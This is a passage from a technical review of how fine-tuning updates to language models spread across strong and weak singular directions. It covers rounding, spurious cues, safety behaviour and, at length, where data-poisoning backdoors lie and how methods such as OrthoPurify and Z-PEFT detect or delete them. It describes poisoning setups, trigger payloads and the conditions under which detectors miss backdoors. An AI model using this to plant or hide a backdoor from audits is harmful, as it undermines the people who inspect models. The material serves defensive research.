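After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, which is based on scores for the model's own answers, or preference tuning, which is based on comparisons between pairs of answers. These stages often change the weights much less. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that updates from supervised fine-tuning and from distillation (training on another model's outputs) were 10 to 100 times larger than those from reinforcement learning.

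They also found that reinforcement learning gives more concentrated updates, with a larger share of the total in the strongest direction and in the strongest 1%. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that supervised fine-tuning gave the most concentrated updates of the objectives it compared, on all three measures. The two studies used different models, tasks and alternatives to supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they don't support a general rule either. Comparisons also depend on the measure. Altaf's preference run had about half the stable rank of the instruction run on the same model, but their energy ranks were almost equal, at 53.6% and 54.1%.

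Both comparisons use shares of an update's norm, which is the square root of its energy. A direction with 30% of the norm has only 9% of the energy, so norm shares make the head look larger than energy shares would.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, to solve programming problems. One copy was rewarded only if its program passed every test, while another had to pass only the small tests. They decomposed the difference between these two copies' weights. The ten strongest directions held only 10% to 19% of the energy in each layer, and even the strongest fifth held less than 80% in every type of matrix.

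That difference is not an ordinary fine-tuning update. Both copies had already gone through reinforcement learning from the same starting point, so the subtraction cancels whatever the two runs learned in common. If the common part was concentrated in a few directions, each copy's full update would have a larger share of its energy in its largest directions than these figures suggest.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, examined complete updates from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In almost every matrix, they found one large singular value, then a rapid drop, then a long and nearly straight decline. In their plots, almost all of the energy lies after the first value. The first direction alone was so small that they had to scale it up to the size of the whole update before testing its effect.

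Ye and colleagues take the regular decline as evidence that training, not random noise, produced the tail. This inference is weak, because the singular values of Gaussian noise also decline regularly. In a large square noise matrix, the sorted singular values also drop quickly at first, to about 40% of the largest at the halfway point, and then fall almost in a straight line to zero. The straight tail therefore doesn't distinguish these updates from noise, although the large first value does.

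*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tracked the update's spectrum during training. In the reference run, the effective rank first fell as a few directions became dominant, then partly recovered and levelled off. Across 12 settings, covering Qwen and Llama models and both preference and reinforcement-learning methods, the largest directions were more dominant at the end of training than early on, but the tail did not disappear. These were mainly LoRA adapters, though. The adapter in the reference run had at most 64 directions per matrix, so at most 48 lay beyond the 16 strongest, whereas full fine-tuning can leave thousands.

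### Tail directions made by rounding

The usual 16-bit format for published weights, bf16, keeps about two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring storable values near a weight w is between |w|/256 and |w|/128, and it doubles each time |w| rises past a power of two.

If the training software keeps the weights in bf16, a training step that moves a weight by less than half the gap between neighbouring bf16 values has no effect. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) gives the example of a step of 0.00001, which cannot change any weight larger than about 0.004. In the part of the robot-control model SmolVLA that chooses actions, 88% of the weights are larger than that. In Altaf's first runs, which had this fault, 77% to 98% of the weights never moved.

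The usual remedy is to keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights during training. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that small steps add up in this copy until their sum is large enough to change the rounded 16-bit value. But the released weights are still in 16 bits, so each one contains a rounding error.

These errors can create directions that training never produced. Suppose that training raises all four weights of a 2 by 2 matrix by 0.6 units. This update has a single direction, with σ = 1.2. Now suppose that the storable values are 1 unit apart for three of the weights and 2 units apart for the fourth, which is larger. The first three round up to a change of 1, and the fourth rounds back to 0. The published update is

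[1 1; 1 0],

where the semicolon separates the rows. It has two directions, with singular values of about 1.62 and 0.62. The second holds 13% of the energy, and rounding created it. In a matrix with thousands of rows and columns, the errors vary from weight to weight much as noise does, and they spread over nearly all the directions.

To estimate how far up the spectrum rounding errors could reach, Altaf simulated them in both models of each released pair and took the largest singular value of the result as a rounding floor. Rounding alone cannot produce a direction stronger than this floor. Another check is the share of update entries that are exactly zero because both models store the same value.

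| Update | Size relative to the weights | Entries exactly zero | Directions above the rounding floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, base to assistant | 8.4% | 2.1% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to assistant | 1.2% | 14.0% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 1B, preference tuning | 0.4% | 38.8% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 51.6% | 3% |

Rounding is a minor concern for most of the released pairs, where at least 91% of the directions are above the floor. In the two small OLMo updates, only 13% and 3% are above it. That is about 270 and 60 directions in a matrix with 2,048, and everything weaker could be rounding. The threshold count still puts these updates at 91% and 92% of full rank.

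The simulation probably overstates the problem because it treats the errors in the two models as independent. When a weight hardly moves, it rounds the same way in both models and the errors cancel.

Rounding also affects the figures from Mukherjee and colleagues, whose models were all in bf16. A rank computed with a very small tolerance includes any directions that rounding created, so 99% of full rank does not necessarily mean that training used 99% of the directions. Rounding also partly explains the unchanged weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that reinforcement learning tends to make only tiny changes to certain weights, and that the 16-bit format exaggerates this tendency by hiding those changes.

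### The energy beyond the first twenty directions

Published tables rarely give the energy share of the 20 strongest directions, but stable rank sets an upper limit on it. No direction has more energy than the strongest one, so the k strongest directions together hold at most a fraction k divided by the stable rank of the total energy.

In Altaf's instruction update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the feed-forward output matrices have an average stable rank of about 125, or 13.9% of 896. For a matrix with that stable rank, the 20 largest directions hold at most 20/125 = 16% of the energy, which leaves at least 84% in the tail. The attention output matrices are more concentrated, with an average stable rank of about 51, and the same calculation leaves at least 61% in the tail. These results are consistent with the low shares Bulut measured in feed-forward output matrices.

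The tail's share tends to grow with the width of the model, because k, the number of directions counted as largest, stays fixed while the total number rises. In the released Qwen3-8B update, stable rank averages 8.2% of its maximum. At that average, a matrix with 4,096 directions would have a stable rank of about 336, so its 20 strongest directions could hold at most 6% of the energy.

For very concentrated updates, the limit doesn't determine how much lies outside the largest directions. At the average stable rank of the OLMo preference update, the largest 20 of 2,048 directions could hold anywhere up to about 80% of the update's energy.

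One set of Altaf's measurements gives the tail's energy directly. To test edits that weaken the tail, Altaf divided the directions of the Qwen3-0.6B update into three groups by strength. The strongest group, about 12% of the directions, held 41% of the energy. The middle group, about 71%, held 57% to 58%, and the weakest 17% held almost none. In a matrix with 1,024 directions, the middle group would contain about 730, each with an average of 0.08% of the energy.

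An audit of the top 20 directions would miss that whole group and most of the directions above it. The name "low-energy tail" is misleading because, although each direction in the tail is weak, together they often hold most of the update's energy.

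## Which learned behaviours depend on the weak directions?

An update's singular values don't show whether any behaviour depends on the tail, even when the tail holds most of the energy, as it often does. Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned the same models on five datasets. Within each model, the five spectra were almost indistinguishable, but removing the tail affected behaviour quite differently depending on the dataset.

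Deleting some of the directions gives more direct evidence, because any change in behaviour then comes from the removal. But deletion also makes the update smaller, which leaves the model closer to its base, and the base may never have had the behaviour. A change after deletion therefore doesn't show that the behaviour was "in" the removed directions. A good experiment includes a comparison that shrinks the update by the same amount without favouring the head or the tail.

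### Shortcuts that disappear with the tail

The best evidence that an unwanted behaviour can depend on the tail comes from Sun and Troitskii's work on spurious cues, which are features that go with the right answer in the training data but don't determine it. In CivilComments, a set of online comments, mentions of certain identity groups often coincide with the label "toxic", so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as toxic. In the other three datasets, the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) or whether evidence supports a claim (FEVER). The cue in all three is how many words the two texts share.

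Sun and Troitskii fully fine-tuned three models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each dataset with three random seeds. They measured reliance on the cue by the gap, which is accuracy on examples where the cue helps minus accuracy on examples where it misleads. They then truncated every update matrix, keeping between 90% and 5% of its directions.

In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, some level of truncation narrowed the gap while lowering accuracy by less than 2 points. The gap shrank by between 23% (Gemma on MNLI) and 68% (Qwen2.5-0.5B on CivilComments), and by more than 30% in eleven of the twelve combinations. The best levels kept 5% to 20% of the directions. In a matrix with 896 directions, 5% is 45, so an audit of the top 20 directions would include none of those whose removal narrowed the gap.

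These figures are somewhat inflated because Sun and Troitskii measured the gap at every level and then picked the best level for each combination. Their abstract calls the largest reduction fivefold, but a 68% cut is about threefold.

They ran two controls to check whether the ranking mattered. When they kept the k weakest directions instead of the k strongest, accuracy collapsed faster than the gap narrowed. Keeping k random directions gave results between those two.

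A third control trained LoRA adapters of several sizes on CivilComments. If limiting an update to a few directions were enough to remove the shortcut, small adapters should lack it too. But at equal accuracy, the adapters relied on the cue more than the truncated models did. This held for all three base models, though the difference was smaller for the larger ones. Some of the smallest adapters had a narrow gap only because they had not fully learned the task.

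Sun and Troitskii suggest that unrestricted training puts broad, consistent patterns into the strong directions and less consistent ones into the weak directions, while an adapter has to fit both into the same small space. They call this a working hypothesis and did not examine the directions.

The shortcut also had no consistent location in the network. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on CivilComments, truncating only the feed-forward matrices, or only the second half of the layers, produced much of the full effect. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, none of the tested subsets did.

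### A marker that was the only thing to learn

Sun and Troitskii's fifth dataset uses a cue closer to a backdoor trigger, which is more reliable than a natural cue. They put a fixed string in front of every negative film review in the training set. The base model could already tell positive reviews from negative ones with about 88% accuracy, and the string predicted the label perfectly, so the string was the only thing left to learn. In the test set, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones had the string. The fine-tuned model scored about 51% on that set, which is chance, with a gap of 83 points.

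This shortcut was hard to remove. With 20% of the directions left, the gap in Qwen2.5-0.5B had narrowed by only 24%. With 5% left, the gap was about 4 points and accuracy had returned to 87%. Sun and Troitskii conclude that when fine-tuning teaches only the shortcut, the shortcut fills the whole update, and truncation removes it only by shrinking the update until little more than the base model remains.

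They support this by noting that accuracy rose as the gap closed on this test, but stayed flat as it closed on the natural datasets. This is weak support. The marker made the model wrong on this test, so removing its influence would raise accuracy whichever part of the update held the shortcut. The more informative result is that three quarters of the gap remained without the weakest 80% of the directions.

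If that is right, where a trigger lies depends on what else the training taught. If the trigger is the main thing the model learned from fine-tuning, it should lie at least partly among the stronger directions, although 20% of the 896 directions is 179, far more than auditors examine. A typical backdoor falls between the two kinds of dataset, because its trigger is as reliable as the marker but most of the training examples are ordinary ones without it. Sun and Troitskii did not test that combination.

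### Selective removal, or just a smaller update?

Sun and Troitskii acknowledge another possible explanation for their main result, that truncation partly returns the model to its base. In their updates, the strongest 73% to 78% of the directions hold 90% of the energy, so dropping the weakest 80% removes at least 30% of the energy, and probably more than half. This moves the model back towards a base that never learned the cue from this dataset. On a test balanced between the two groups, the move may reduce accuracy only slightly, because the shortcut was causing errors. They write that each reduction may come mostly from selective removal, mostly from this return to the base, or from a mixture.

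The controls don't rule out the possibility that the size of the update alone explains the result, because they match the number of directions kept but not their energy. In these updates, a random 20% of the directions holds about 20% of the energy on average, the weakest 20% holds less than 10%, and the strongest 20% holds more than either. The control models were therefore closer to the base model than the truncated ones were, which could by itself explain why they lost the task sooner. The experiments lack a control that multiplies the whole update by a single factor, shrinking every direction in the same proportion.

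Altaf made that comparison for mathematical ability rather than spurious cues. Altaf started with Timber, an edit that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025 to improve post-trained models by weakening the tails of their updates. On Qwen3-0.6B, Timber's tail has 1.1% of the update's energy. Altaf also tried halving a larger tail, with 59% of the energy, and shrinking the whole update uniformly to the size it had after that halving. The table gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths problems.

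| Edit to the update | Problems | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small tail (1.1% of energy) multiplied by 0.2 | 1,319 | 0.0 (−0.8 to +0.8) |
| Small tail multiplied by 0.5 | 1,319 | +0.7 (0.0 to +1.6) |
| Small tail deleted | 300 | +0.5 (−1.3 to +2.3) |
| Large tail (59% of energy) multiplied by 0.5 | 1,319 | +0.6 (−0.5 to +1.7) |
| Large tail deleted | 300 | −4.2 (−6.9 to −1.4) |
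| Whole update multiplied by about 0.75 | 1,319 | +3.4 (+2.4 to +4.5) |

Neither weakening nor deleting the small tail had a measurable effect. Deleting the large tail lowered the score by 4.2 points, but it also reduced the share of attempts that reached a final boxed answer from 96.5% to 90.6%, so unfinished answers, rather than worse reasoning, may account for much of the loss. Shrinking the whole update evenly worked better than both ways of weakening a tail. On this test, the size of the update mattered, and there was no added benefit from choosing which directions to weaken.

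The same pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Multiplying the large tail by 0.2 lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, and shrinking the update evenly by the same total amount lowered it by 3.1 points, though both intervals just include zero. This is a weak test because the unedited model scored 25.9% on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

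Altaf's results do not refute Sun and Troitskii. Qwen3-0.6B's base version already solves more than half of the GSM8K problems, so the test measures little of what the update taught. On CivilComments, the truncated Qwen2.5-0.5B kept its fine-tuned accuracy of about 81% while losing most of the gap. Shrinking the whole update evenly could have the same effect if it weakens the model's task performance less than its reliance on the cue. Until someone runs that comparison on the four datasets, it is plausible but not established that the shortcuts are in the tail.

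Shrinking an update can reduce harmfulness even when the removed directions are chosen at random. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers. They then removed the parts of this update that lay along the strongest directions of the earlier alignment-training update. As they removed more, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate and lowered accuracy less. Because the removed directions came from the alignment update, the experiment doesn't show whether the harmful behaviour depended on the strong or weak directions of the fine-tuning update.

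### Tails that work only with their own heads

Deleting the head and running only the tail can mislead us about what the tail does. Zhang and colleagues trained two adapters from the same base model by preference tuning, one on tasks that mostly had short, direct solutions and the other on tasks that needed several steps. Each adapter had 64 directions, and the strongest 16 formed the head. They tested the base model with the whole adapter, the head alone or the tail alone, using tasks like those in training and trap tasks, which were designed to expose shortcuts and brittle pattern-matching.

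| Adapter and test | Base model | Whole adapter | Head alone | Tail alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, tasks like training | 16.1% | 22.6% | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| Direct, trap tasks | 32.9% | 50.6% | 21.2% | 31.9% |
| Multi-step, tasks like training | 16.1% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 15.9% |
| Multi-step, trap tasks | 32.9% | 46.0% | 45.4% | 29.9% |

The tail alone did almost nothing, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the head determines most of the visible behaviour. But in three of these four rows, the head alone did worse than no adapter. Adding the tail to the head raised the direct adapter's score from 0.7% to 22.6% on tasks like those in training, so that skill depended on both. However, the scoring counted only answers that followed a fixed marker in the output, so the head alone may have disrupted the format rather than the ability itself.

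Zhang and colleagues also joined the head of each adapter to the tail of the other. The mixed adapters scored within about 3 points, on average, of the head alone, and 11 to 18 points from the whole adapter that the head came from. A tail from another training run therefore did not restore the whole adapter's score, which means the original tail's contribution was specific to the head it had trained with.

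Another experiment removed the adapter's 16 strongest directions after every training step. The resulting models scored exactly the same as the base model on every group of tasks. Zhang and colleagues take this to show that the tail is weak, but identical scores suggest that the repeated removal prevented the models from learning anything, in which case the experiment doesn't test the tail.

In other updates the tail has a clear effect by itself. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in π0.5, a robot-control model, the four strongest directions of each update preserved nearly all the gains from reinforcement learning. The rest of the update, applied alone, made the robot perform worse than the base model on five of six benchmarks.

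The strong and weak parts of an update can also contribute to the same skill. In *Learning to Foresee* (2026), the strongest 10% of the directions raised a small model's reasoning accuracy from 23.3% to 40.3%, and the weakest half raised it to about 30%. An auditor who removed either part and still saw the skill might wrongly conclude that the other part contained all of it.

### Safety behaviour

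If refusals depend only on the strongest directions of an update, they should survive when the weaker ones are removed. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LoX* on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B models that they had trained to refuse harmful requests. They kept only the strongest directions of the safety-training update and sent each model 100 harmful requests. Three directions per matrix restored full refusal in most of the models. The Llama model trained on the most examples, 65,600, needed six.

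On average, the ten strongest directions of that Llama update had 38.7% of its norm, and so only about 15% of its energy. The refusals persisted when nearly all the rest was removed, and an audit of the top 20 directions would have covered every direction required for them. The scoring counted a response as a failure only when another model gave it the highest harm rating, so a garbled answer would also have counted as safe. Even so, this is a clear case in which the strongest directions were enough to preserve a learned behaviour.

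Ye and colleagues found a different result in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. They kept only the strongest direction of each update and tested the models on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions. Four of the five models lost between 3.8 and 4.5 points on SafetyBench and about 3 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The fifth, a Llama model that had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, improved from 45.2% to 66.1% on SafetyBench.

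Ye and colleagues infer that the weaker directions maintain safety and general knowledge. The inference is shaky because they enlarged the one remaining direction to match the size of the whole update, and a direction with 9% of the energy has to grow more than threefold to do that. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.3% on SafetyBench, a related model trained to reason scored 77.4%, and the version with one enlarged direction scored 73.2%. Reinforcement learning had apparently added no safety knowledge that the tail could have held, so the enlarged direction may have damaged knowledge the model already had.

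In a separate experiment, they reduced the update to its strongest direction after every ten training steps. The models earned lower rewards on their training puzzles but were only marginally less accurate on new ones. The weaker directions therefore seem to have improved training performance in ways that mostly didn't transfer, which resembles what Sun and Troitskii propose for spurious cues.

Most of these results fit the idea that the main behaviour taught in training lies in stronger directions than its side effects. Refusal was the main behaviour Perin and colleagues trained, and it lay in the strongest directions. The spurious cues were a side effect of learning another task, and they seem to have lain in weaker ones. But the experiments differ in model, data and training method, and none varied how much of the training data taught the behaviour, so the pattern is only suggestive.

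### The cost of running a truncated update

The performance lost by keeping only the strongest directions of an update depends on the type of training. Cai and colleagues found that the single strongest direction recovered about 99% of the reasoning performance gains from reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation needed many more directions.

The 99% figure doesn't apply to ordinary truncation, because Cai and colleagues also enlarged the strongest direction to the size of the whole update. Performance rose quickly as they enlarged it and levelled off at about 70% of that size. Ye and colleagues also needed to enlarge the direction. A user who truncated such an update to its strongest direction without enlarging it might lose most of the skill along with the tail.

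Engineers who compress updates to store many fine-tuned versions of one model in less space have met the same problem. Altaf notes that *Delta-CoMe* (2024) found plain truncation harmful. Its method instead stores the strong directions with high precision and weaker ones with fewer bits, and comes close to the original model on maths, code and chat. *Principled SVD-based Delta Compression via Quantization Error Minimization* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) chose the precision of each direction by formal optimisation. It improved on *Delta-CoMe* by 22.3% on competition maths but only 6.1% on questions about images, so the handling of the weaker directions may matter more for difficult tasks.

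According to *D-QRELO* (2026), earlier compression methods do much worse on models fine-tuned with large datasets, because the updates and their singular values are larger, which makes the compression errors larger. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) shows that deleting the weakest fifth of the directions in a model's output matrix harms prediction more than deleting a random fifth, though it tested this on complete weights, not on a fine-tuning update.

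Image generators show most clearly what truncation removes first. *Delta-SVD* (2025) truncates updates that teach a generator to draw one subject from a few photographs. At 531 megabytes, the truncated update matched the original. At 6.9 megabytes, the score for likeness to the photographs fell from 0.743 to 0.661, while the score for following the text prompt rose from 0.214 to 0.228. The generator was reverting to its base model, which follows prompts well but was not trained on the subject.

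## Where do backdoors lie when nobody tries to hide them?

Sun and Troitskii studied spurious cues that were in the training data by accident. A backdoor is planted deliberately, but whoever poisons the data usually doesn't try to control which directions of the update the backdoor uses. The most detailed evidence on where such backdoors end up comes from OrthoPurify, Yang and colleagues' method for deleting suspect directions from models that answer questions about images.

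### How OrthoPurify chooses directions

In the main experiments, the attacker fine-tunes only the projector, a small network that turns the image encoder's output into input for the language model. The attacker trains it on 3,000 images with questions and answers. In at least a tenth of these examples, the image contains a visual trigger and the answer contains the phrase "you have been hacked lol". The defender has the projector's original weights and 64 clean examples.

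The defender first fine-tunes the original projector on the clean examples for eight steps. For each matrix, the defender then takes the ten strongest input directions of this short clean update and the ten strongest of the suspect update, and places them in the columns of two matrices, V_clean and V_suspect. A singular value decomposition compares the two sets:

V_suspectᵀ V_clean = P diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θ₁₀) Qᵀ.

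The θs are called principal angles. An angle near 0° means that both sets contain the corresponding direction, and an angle near 90° means that the clean set lacks it. The defender flags every angle above 50°, and the matching columns of V_suspect P are the directions to delete.

Suppose k = 2, the clean update's strongest input directions are e₁ and e₃, and the suspect's are e₁ and e₂, all perpendicular to one another. The angles are 0° and 90°, so the defender deletes e₂. The result is the same if the suspect's two strongest directions are (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2, because these span the same plane. The defender still flags e₂, although both ranked directions are at 45° to it. An auditor who read the ranked directions one at a time would find the task and the backdoor mixed in each.

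Yang and colleagues argue that a few clean steps are enough because an update is a sum of gradients, whose main directions appear early. Averaging over T steps shrinks the random part of the gradient in proportion to 1/√T. The error in the ten directions is then at most the size of this random part divided by the gap between the tenth and eleventh singular values. This argument is weak when the singular values fall slowly, because the gap is then small. Their measurement is more convincing. With only two clean steps, the flagged directions had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to those found using a fully trained clean model.

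### Weak in energy, but among the ten strongest

The singular values of the backdoored updates were nearly identical to those of a clean update, so an auditor who looked only at them would have had little evidence of a backdoor. Yang and colleagues found a clearer difference in the five strongest input directions. Most were within 30° of the clean ones, but in each of the six attacks one was more than 70° away.

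They then deleted the flagged directions, this time choosing from the ten strongest. As controls, they deleted the same number of directions, either random ones from the span of those ten or the ones that best matched the clean update. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on image captions. The attacks differ mainly in their triggers, which range from a visible patch of noise (BadNet) to a slight warping of the whole image (WaNet).

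| Attack | Directions deleted | Energy in flagged directions | Attack success before | After deleting flagged | After deleting random (average) | After deleting best-matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet | 3 | 3.4% | 99% | 0% | 71% | 84% |
| Blended | 5 | 5.8% | 98% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| WaNet | 4 | 4.5% | 99% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| ISSBA | 6 | 3.0% | 98% | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| TrojVLM | 5 | 12.9% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 93% |
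| VLOOD | 7 | 14.9% | 82% | 0% | 43% | 4% |

These controls address a problem with the truncation experiments, where the removal might have worked only because it made the update smaller. The best-matched directions held more energy than the flagged ones in all six attacks (15.4% against 3.4% for BadNet), yet deleting them left four of the six backdoors at least partly working. For the other two, WaNet and ISSBA, deleting them stopped the backdoor but also made the captions noticeably worse. The choice of directions clearly mattered more than the amount of energy they held.

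Yang and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the flagged directions and discarding the rest of the update, and the attack success rate was low. The flagged directions are therefore necessary for these backdoors but mostly not sufficient. They conclude that the backdoor relies on the surrounding directions that training used for the ordinary task.

When k, the number of directions compared, was 3, several of the four attacks tested kept a high success rate after the deletion. When k was 10 or more, all four fell to 0%. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four directions per matrix, close to the three that failed here, though they work with language models rather than projectors.

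A direction can therefore hold a small share of the energy and still rank near the top. In the Blended model, the five flagged directions held about 1.2% of the energy each. Together with the five best-matched directions, they held 32%. The remaining 68% was spread over a thousand or more directions per matrix, or less than 0.07% each on average. Each flagged direction was weak compared with the leading ones but had about 17 times the energy of an average direction in the tail. An audit of the top ten directions would include the part these backdoors depend on, even though their energy share alone makes them look as if they were in the tail.

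A flagged direction is a mixture of the ten strongest directions, so it has no rank of its own. The experiment shows only that each backdoor needed something within the span of those ten, and that the tail, which the deletion leaves unchanged, could not sustain the backdoor without it. Yang and colleagues did not remove the tail separately, so it may also be necessary.

Some of the deleted energy probably had nothing to do with the backdoor. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to four clean models, it flagged directions in all of them. Two clean training runs also differ in their weaker directions, which may explain why one direction stood out among the top five but three to seven crossed the threshold among the top ten. A flagged direction alone is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. Deleting the flagged directions did little harm to three of the clean models but lowered the fourth's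 score on questions about images from 71.0 to 66.9.

The deletion also worked beyond the examples in the table. It brought attack success to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. It worked when the attacker fine-tuned all 7 billion parameters of LLaVA. When the attacker trained a LoRA adapter, the success of one attack fell to 0% and that of another to 1.6%. In a model whose image encoder contained the backdoor, attack success fell from 97% to 7%, while clean images produced the target output 3% of the time. But all of these models process images, and the triggers were visual. None of the attackers described here tried to evade the method, though Yang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about it.

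### Do backdoored adapters have unusual singular values?

These nearly identical spectra seem to conflict with the first version of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*. In it, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) argued that a backdoor is a simple mapping from trigger to response, so it dominates an adapter's update and concentrates the update's singular values. They trained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, added up the updates to the four attention matrices in one layer, and computed five statistics from the sum. A classifier based on these statistics labelled 97 of 100 test adapters correctly.

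The evidence for concentration was weaker than that accuracy suggests. The classifier gave the most weight to the kurtosis of the update's individual entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme but doesn't measure the singular values. The paper's worked example of a poisoned adapter is also impossible. It has a largest singular value of 8.5 and a total norm of 12.3. The sum of the singular values can't be smaller than the norm, so the largest can make up at most 8.5/12.3 = 69% of that sum, but the example puts it at 92%.

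The later version covers adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Its method analyses each of the four attention matrices separately and perfectly distinguishes poisoned from clean adapters in all three families. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues have also revised their explanation, and now report that the signal is spread over several statistics and matrices, with the most informative one depending on the model family. They use AUC to measure how well a statistic separates the two groups. AUC is the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Concentration alone had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.83, and the largest singular value and the total norm separated the groups less well.

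In *Z-PEFT* (2026), Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues tested the first version's design on a different collection of adapters, for Llama-2-7B. When they trained the detector on three attacks and tested it on a fourth, its average AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Even when they trained and tested it on the same attack, it scored 0.45, 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the attacks. This was not an exact replication, because the collection contains updates to only two of the four attention matrices and the chosen layer is at a different relative depth in this model. But the results show that the original pattern is not a general mark of backdoors.

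Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector, Z-PEFT, computes 16 statistics of the singular values for each attention head in every layer, or about 49,000 numbers per adapter. A simple linear classifier trained on these reached an average AUC of 0.94 on attacks absent from its training data. The useful statistics varied from attack to attack. For RIPPLE, an attack on text classifiers, they were mainly concentration and kurtosis, while stable rank mattered most for a backdoor in adapters trained with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the number of directions during training. When AdaLoRA was left out of the detector's training data, its AUC on AdaLoRA adapters was 0.26, meaning it mostly ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

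This success is compatible with the nearly identical spectra that Yang and colleagues found, because a classifier with enough labelled examples can combine thousands of differences too slight to see on a plot. An auditor can use such a classifier to learn whether an adapter resembles known backdoored ones, but not which directions the backdoor depends on.

### Deleting the strongest direction of an adapter

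Fu and Gao (*Suppression Is Not Erasure*, 2026) tested more directly where backdoors lie, using language models with text triggers. They trained adapters with eight directions per matrix on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 50 poisoned ones, whose trigger led the model to output a malicious command. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B adapter, the strongest direction of each update held 44.6% of the energy on average, ranging from 21% to 92%. An even spread would give each direction 12.5%.

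Fu and Gao deleted the strongest component of B, one of the adapter's two thin matrices, throughout the model. Attack success fell from 60.4%, an average over 20 variations on the trigger, to 0%. Before the deletion, the exact trigger had worked every time. But the deletion also damaged ordinary text prediction. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, was 31.2, compared with 24.6 with the whole adapter switched off.

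A second method did less damage. Fu and Gao added various phrases to ordinary prompts, found the output direction along which each matrix's update responded most, and deleted it. Attack success again fell to 0%, with a perplexity of 23.3. Harmless phrases such as "thank you" worked as well as the real trigger, because the adapter amplifies almost any change in the prompt along its strongest output direction. The method succeeded in six of seven model configurations. In the seventh, Spark-X2.6-4B, attack success fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%, which Fu and Gao attribute to a backdoor spread over several directions of similar strength. They also found that a backdoor suppressed this way can return quickly if the model is exposed to poisoned data again.

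These backdoors depended on the strongest direction, while the ones in projectors depended on weaker directions within the top ten. An audit of the top ten directions would cover the ones the backdoor needed in both cases, though an eight-direction adapter has no directions outside the top ten.

### Rank, poison rate and task

Adapter size probably explains part of the difference. The adapter has only eight directions, so the backdoor and the task have to share them. Fu and Gao found that the squared cosine between the backdoor's main output direction and that of ordinary prompts averaged 0.55, whereas two random directions in an eight-dimensional space would average 0.125. In a projector matrix with a thousand or more directions, the backdoor can use directions almost perpendicular to those of the task.

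Among LoRA adapters, however, rank seems to matter less. In the first version of their paper, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues claimed that 16 directions were best for detection, because a backdoor would be too weak in a smaller adapter and would blend into the ordinary update in a larger one. Their later measurements support only a weaker claim. A combined score for how separable clean and poisoned adapters were was 0.61 with 8 directions, 0.79 with 16 and 0.75 with 32. The choice of layer mattered far more, since the score was only 0.07 in layer 9. Z-PEFT also worked well on adapter sizes it hadn't been trained on, with an AUC of at least 0.98 for 8 to 1,024 directions and 0.96 for 2,048.

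The poison rate affects the strongest direction. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the top direction of one matrix into a ranked list of words and recorded where the planted output, "HACKED", or a related word appeared in the first 20. They assigned position 21 if neither appeared. Clean adapters averaged 21.0. Poisoned adapters averaged 20.4 when 1% of the training examples were poisoned, 9.6 at 3% and 4.8 at 5%. At the lowest rate, the list almost always lacked these words, so an auditor who read only the strongest direction would usually have missed the backdoor.

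This trend cannot explain the disagreement, though, because Yang and colleagues used poison rates of 10% to 30%, which should have made their backdoors more prominent. When they varied the rate for BadNet from 10% to 100%, deleting from the top ten reduced attack success to 0% every time. They did not test rates below 10%, where a rare signal is most likely to fall further down the ranking.

The mix of tasks is harder to rule out. The clean adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues came from eight datasets, ranging from maths problems to general instructions, but the paper doesn't state which tasks the poisoned adapters learned. If the mix was different, the classifier may have separated the adapters partly by task. Yang and colleagues compared updates for the same task with and without poison and found that the spectra barely differed.

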